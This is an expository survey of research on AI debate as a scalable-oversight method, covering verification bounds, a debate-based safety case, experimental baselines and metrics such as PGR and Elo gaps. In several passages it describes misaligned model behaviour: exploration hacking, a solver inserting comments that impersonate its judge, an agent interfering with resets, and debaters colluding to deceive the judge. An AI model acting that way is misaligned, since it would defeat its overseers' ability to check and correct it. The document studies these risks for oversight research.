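A false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), so its score can't grow on average. A score that starts at 1, never falls below zero and doesn't grow on average has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, whatever strategy the model uses. A true claim is accepted with probability at least the product, over all the checks needed, of c times the chance that the model answers adequately.

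Unlike most guarantees in the earlier sections, the limit on false acceptance is absolute, but it can require many checks. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets 100 requirements, and an organiser repeatedly checks one at random. If only one requirement fails, a correct check misses it 99 percent of the time. With c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, whereas going through the full list once would take 100. The guaranteed chance of accepting a perfectly good schedule is then 0.9^332, which is practically zero. Raising that guarantee to 90 percent would require the organiser to make a mistake in no more than about one check in 2,800, even if the model always answered adequately.

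Small checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. To check a claimed product of two matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort:

| Method | Highest chance of accepting a wrong product | Lowest chance of accepting a right one |
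|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five random checks meet targets of at most 5 percent and at least 90 percent, but these figures depend on assumed rates of human error. The real c has to hold after every possible dialogue, including one where the model's answers are accurate but hard to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that a success rate averaged over people or tasks isn't evidence for such a bound. They haven't tested whether people can carry out these checks reliably.

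### From an equilibrium to an honest model

A *safety case* is an argument that a system should be safe for a particular use, with the evidence for each step. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a report, after which the company resets the data centre. Developers train the agent through debate, with a model simulating the human judge. In this sketch, "honest" means giving correct answers.

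Nobody can check those answers directly, so the argument relies on a hypothetical computation, M, that is far too large to run. M expands every possible argument and counterargument and consults simulated human judges at the end of every branch. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single branch.

| Step in the argument | Support in the 2025 sketch |
|---|---|
| Efficient debaters at an equilibrium exist | A proof, which the debate protocol must supply |
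| Training has settled down | Diminishing returns and reasonable-looking outputs |
| It has settled near the global equilibrium | Weak evidence, and no known way to rule out unexplored strategies |
| Answers there match those of M, give or take small errors | A proof, which the protocol must supply |
| M's answers are mostly true, even with small errors | Theory and tests of human judges, but no evidence yet for stability |
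| The error rate stays low during deployment | Continued training |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Analysis of possible attacks and limits on what the agent can do |

Prover-estimator debate, still unpublished when the sketch appeared, was meant to supply the proofs. Its corrected theorem provides part of what was needed, but it holds only on average over questions, and training may not find the debaters that the theorem proves exist.

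Buhl and colleagues consider *exploration hacking* the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, though they call this mostly a hunch. A model doing this could avoid trying a strong counterargument so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't exploration hacking, but if Bob was holding back, he could keep doing so. Buhl and colleagues expect a robust guarantee to require new methods for looking inside models.

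Reaching the equilibrium helps only if the judge rewards the right answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training with current models, unless developers restrict the players. Buhl and colleagues expect random human errors to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones. The last example from Lechner and colleagues supports this distinction, since the wrong verdicts came at random times but always favoured the wrong answer. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explicitly assumes that M is safe with the answers people actually give, including their systematic errors.

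M can also fail when every individual judgement is right. A debater might define the same term differently in two subclaims, so that each is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Some truths may also be learnable only from experience with many examples, which would make them hard to defend by deductive argument.

During deployment, developers would keep debating the agent's actions and retraining it. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, b the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, and ε′ the error rate at the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, could then be on the order of

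ρb√T + ρε′T

Averaged over decisions, the first term becomes negligible as T grows, but the second stays at ρε′. With an error rate of 1 percent, a million decisions can include 10,000 errors, each with a loss of up to ρ. The argument therefore covers only *low-stakes* settings, where serious harm requires many bad actions.

Even there, an average error rate may not be enough. Suppose each run contains 1,000 actions and it takes 30 bad ones to sabotage a report. If 1 percent of actions are bad and errors are independent, the chance of at least 30 in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent could also average 1 percent by taking 30 bad actions in every third run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the data centre to stop runs from coordinating, and using a report only if it passes several further debates. They acknowledge that the agent might interfere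 with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same model.

Holland and colleagues show that a guarantee of correct answers also does not cover a debater's other aims, such as choosing which true arguments to make in order to pass on information about an unrelated question.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument isn't strong with the techniques available in 2025. They still see a use for it in early, tightly contained systems that could help with alignment research. For high-stakes settings, they suggest generating many candidate actions and applying debate before the agent acts, but they are far from confident that this would work.

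## Debate experiments and the baselines they are measured against

The safety case in the previous section works only if debate judges usually favour the right answer. Experiments can measure how often they do, but researchers mostly report whether debate "helps", meaning that the judge did better than under some baseline. That baseline is the comparison class, and a judge can beat a weak baseline while still being wrong much of the time.

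### The usual baselines

Four baselines are common:

- *Direct answering*: the judge answers the question without any help.
- *Judge alone*: the judge sees an answer proposed by a stronger model, with no arguments about it, and decides whether it is right.
- *Assigned consultancy*: a single stronger model, the consultant, argues for an answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. The experimenters choose the answer, and they choose the wrong one half the time.
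- *Open consultancy*: the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers.

Zhang and colleagues trace consultancy to a 2023 experiment by Michael and co-authors. They point out that oversight of a deployed model often has the same structure: one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But experimenters choose at random which answer the model will defend, and this doesn't happen in deployment.

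Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss lowers the baseline a great deal. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the consultant knows the right one 84 percent of the time, and the judge accepts whatever the consultant argues for. The judge is then right 84 percent of the time in open consultancy but only 50 percent in assigned consultancy. If the same judge is right 75 percent of the time after a debate, debate is 25 points better than assigned consultancy and 9 points worse than open consultancy. A less trusting judge who accepts 80 percent of the consultant's answers, whether or not they are true, is still right half the time in assigned consultancy.

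Assigned consultancy has a purpose, because a scheming model might deliberately defend wrong answers. Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that letting even such a model choose its side can work if developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

### From hidden texts to shared information

The most encouraging early results came from debates about a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave AI debaters a science-fiction story and a question with two possible answers. The judge saw only their arguments, along with quotations that software had checked against the story.

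| Judge | Direct answering | Assigned consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points over direct answering, but by only 10 points over consultancy. An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so even a good debate was much less useful than access to the text.

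Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, including questions in mathematics and logic. Debate still beat assigned consultancy but had little or no advantage over direct answering. Only one of the two judges the researchers considered most informative gained significantly. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

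On the text questions with no hidden source, an open consultant, which chooses the answer it argues for, picked the right one 84 percent of the time. Judges were about as accurate or more accurate with this consultant than in a debate where one debater chose its side. But they believed the consultant almost as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debate, they accepted right answers somewhat less often and rejected wrong ones much more often.

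Which protocol is more accurate therefore depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 95 percent of a consultant's right answers and rejects 10 percent of its wrong ones, but in debate accepts 85 percent of right answers and rejects 50 percent of wrong ones. Consultancy is more accurate if the model is right more than 80 percent of the time, and debate is more accurate if it is right less often than that. With a model that is right half the time, the judge is right in 67.5 percent of debates and 52.5 percent of consultancies. An overseer who doesn't know how often the model is right can't use average accuracy to choose between the protocols.

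### Five pairings of debaters and judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. Open consultancy does not force the model to defend wrong answers, so debate gains no advantage from forced lies in the baseline. In the paper's version of debate, a strong model called the proposer writes a solution. A second instance of the same model, the critic, states whether it agrees, and the two then argue for two rounds. A weaker judge, who can see the whole task, decides whether the solution is correct. Consultancy uses the same setup without the critic.

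The tasks were 976 programming problems from the benchmark CodeContests+, where a solution has to pass hidden tests, and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where it has to match the target grid exactly.

Accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, since most of the solutions were correct. The researchers therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to approvals and rejections. The F1 score for approvals is

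2 × correct approvals / (2 × correct approvals + all errors)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for approvals and rejections. If 74 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 74 percent. Its F1 scores are 0.85 for approvals and 0 for rejections, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

The last column below follows from the published error rates:

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in macro-F1 points | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate | Wrong solutions still approved after debate |
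|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5% | 12.1% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 19.2% | 8.3% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30.3% | 19.3% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% | 16.9% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% | 22.4% | 43% |

The top three gains are statistically significant and the other two are not. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points, so the top three gains range from about 7 to 16 points. In the bottom two pairings, the data rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

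Most of the improvement came from fewer false approvals. As a share of all verdicts, these fell by 7.3 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, 10.0 for Gemini and 9.2 for Opus, while false rejections changed by less than 3 points. This matters if the verdicts are used as rewards in training, because a false approval rewards the model for bad work.

Even in the Opus pairing, where debate produced the biggest gain, the judge still approved 22 of the 47 wrong solutions after debate. That is no better than the result in the two pairings where debate made no difference. Nearly a quarter of the solutions the Opus judge approved were wrong. The gain was large partly because this judge had done so poorly in consultancy, where it approved about 33 of the wrong solutions.

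### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the three successful pairings from the others. The critic has to be better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 alone and 0.83 after a debate, while the critic's own verdicts scored about 0.86. The judge ended within 3 points of the critic in all three successful pairings, so the critic's accuracy seems to have determined the judge's. The critic's mistakes also explain much of the remaining error. The Opus critic itself endorsed 24 of the 47 wrong solutions, which gave the judge little reason to reject them. In the unsuccessful pairings, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge alone and the smaller Qwen critic was less than one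 point better.

A programming example shows what checking involves. The task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's code accepted totals that were too small for any tree. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs, saw them pass and approved the code. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived it, constructed a new input that broke the code, and rejected the code.

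In another problem, the code printed 4 for an input of 0 instead of 1, and the critic pointed out that the code failed on that input. The gpt-oss judge described a special case for 0 that didn't exist in the code, and approved the solution with 99 percent confidence.

Such lapses were common in the unsuccessful pairings. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16 to 31 percent with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate also fell, from 61–67 percent to 25–53 percent, while the other three judges stayed at 78 percent or above. An AI model labelled these transcripts, and nobody has yet compared its labels with a human reviewer's.

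The critic's advantage over the judge predicted whether debate helped. A more obvious explanation is that the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that advantage did not predict success. It was present in every pairing, including those where debate didn't help.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the verdict after a full debate matched the verdict after the critic's opening statement alone in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. The theoretical protocols use later rounds to narrow a dispute to something a person can settle, but the debaters in these experiments were not trained to do that. The results therefore support using a single critique when labelling answers with current models, but they are only weak evidence about the theoretical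 protocols.

Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. Both parts of the condition held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so it is hard to separate the condition's effect from that of general ability.

### A better baseline and a smaller gain

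The researchers then judged the same debates from the larger Qwen pairing again, using a stronger judge and a prompt without the earlier instruction to be sceptical.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.69 | 0.83 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.77 | 0.85 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.81 | 0.84 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.82 | 0.84 | 2 (not significant) |

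The gain falls from 14 points in the top row to 2 in the bottom row because consultancy improves, while debate does no worse. The sceptical prompt had led the weaker judge to overrule correct solutions when it heard only one side, and this flaw in the baseline accounted for about half of the original gain. A developer who tracked only the gain might conclude that debate had stopped working, when the judge just needed it less.

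A fairer baseline doesn't always remove debate's gain. Debate uses more computation than consultancy, so the researchers also tried two independent consultants. Using two made no significant difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the judge's score by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

Absolute error rates depend on a reliable answer key. In an earlier experiment by the same group, on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, debate appeared to raise the false approval rate from 30 percent with the judge alone to 90 percent. The group traced this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, which failed some solutions that met the specification. When they reviewed the benchmark, they found problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks.

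### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared judges' opinions after a debate with their opinions before it. They recruited 507 people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, once before hearing the AI debaters and again afterwards. By design, about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

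The share of right answers rose significantly with debate, from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with assigned consultancy. The changes differ by almost 19 points, but the final scores differ by only about 9 because the debate group started 10 points lower. Its final score was about 8 points above the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. Judges' confidence was a limited guide to their accuracy. Those who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time. A confidence-weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

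Of the AI judges with no induced beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that was just short of significant. Claude Sonnet 4 still finished 21 points ahead of the human judges, who had gained from debate. This doesn't make it the better judge, because the researchers had deliberately balanced the human group with people who held false beliefs. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a similar mix of true and false beliefs through its instructions, it went from 52.3 to 50.8 percent.

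### Performance gap recovered

Some experiments report progress as a share of a gap. In *weak-to-strong* training, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the standard measure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and co-authors introduced in 2023:

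PGR = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when developers train it on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a PGR of 45 percent for debate. In that experiment, a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. Its best accuracy was 72.6 percent when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7 percent when a critic also took part, and 77.3 percent when the true answers supplied the reward. The calculation, with one more decimal place, is

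(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

So the "45 percent" is a gain of about two percentage points, and the model still got a quarter of the problems wrong. The percentage also depends on the floor, which here was training without a critic. The standard floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the judge could solve 66.7 percent of the problems by itself. With that floor, the same result gives a PGR of 76 percent, compared with 56 percent for training without a critic.

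In one respect, the 45 percent understates what debate added. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to exploit the judge. The model began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training almost every solution contained some. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would often end up with the worse, later model. The researchers consider this stability more important than the two points. They also found that with a deliberately weakened judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable, which suggests that rebuttals may help more in training than in a single verdict.

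PGR is least informative when the gap is small. In one test on school mathematics problems in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the weak supervisor scored 11.6 percent and the ceiling was 12.6 percent. A perfect PGR would still leave 87.4 percent of the answers wrong. On two other tasks, the same supervisor scored above the ceiling, which makes the measure meaningless. A small gap also makes PGR noisy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) notes that on a test of 500 questions, each answer moves the score by 0.2 points. If the gap is one point, a single answer moves PGR by 20 percentage points.

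A high PGR also doesn't show that weak supervision was the best option. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a ratio that compares the weakly supervised strong model with the same model trained directly on the available true labels. Suppose the weak supervisor is wrong 40 percent of the time, the strong model it trains is wrong 25 percent of the time, and the ceiling's error is 20 percent. The PGR is 75 percent. But if training on a few hundred true labels would have brought the strong model's error down to 22 percent, the developer should have done that instead.

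These experiments are meant to inform cases where the overseer is much less capable than the system, and the gains seem to shrink in those cases. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were close in size, such as two with 7 billion parameters each, than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one.

### Elo gaps

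Elo ratings, which come from chess, measure players only against each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game and rate the models that play it. If the overseer's rating is G and the system's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11. Shifting both ratings by the same amount doesn't change these odds, so the ratings alone don't show whether the overseer is competent.

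Engels and colleagues compared each model's rating in their debate game, where the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the system, with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. A judge 400 points behind the debaters in general ability is therefore much less than 400 points behind them in the game. On one of the other three question sets, general ability made little difference to performance in either role.

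From these trends, they estimate a 51.7 percent chance of successful oversight across a general gap of 400 points. The estimate allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model that passes helps to oversee a stronger one and every step must succeed. The formula gives only 9 percent for a 400-point gap in the game itself, but even at 51.7 percent, oversight would still fail nearly half the time. Engels and colleagues modelled their debates on those of Kenton and colleagues, where each question has two possible answers, so a judge who tossed a coin would probably win about half of single debates.

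The estimated success rate falls further as the overseen system becomes stronger. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.
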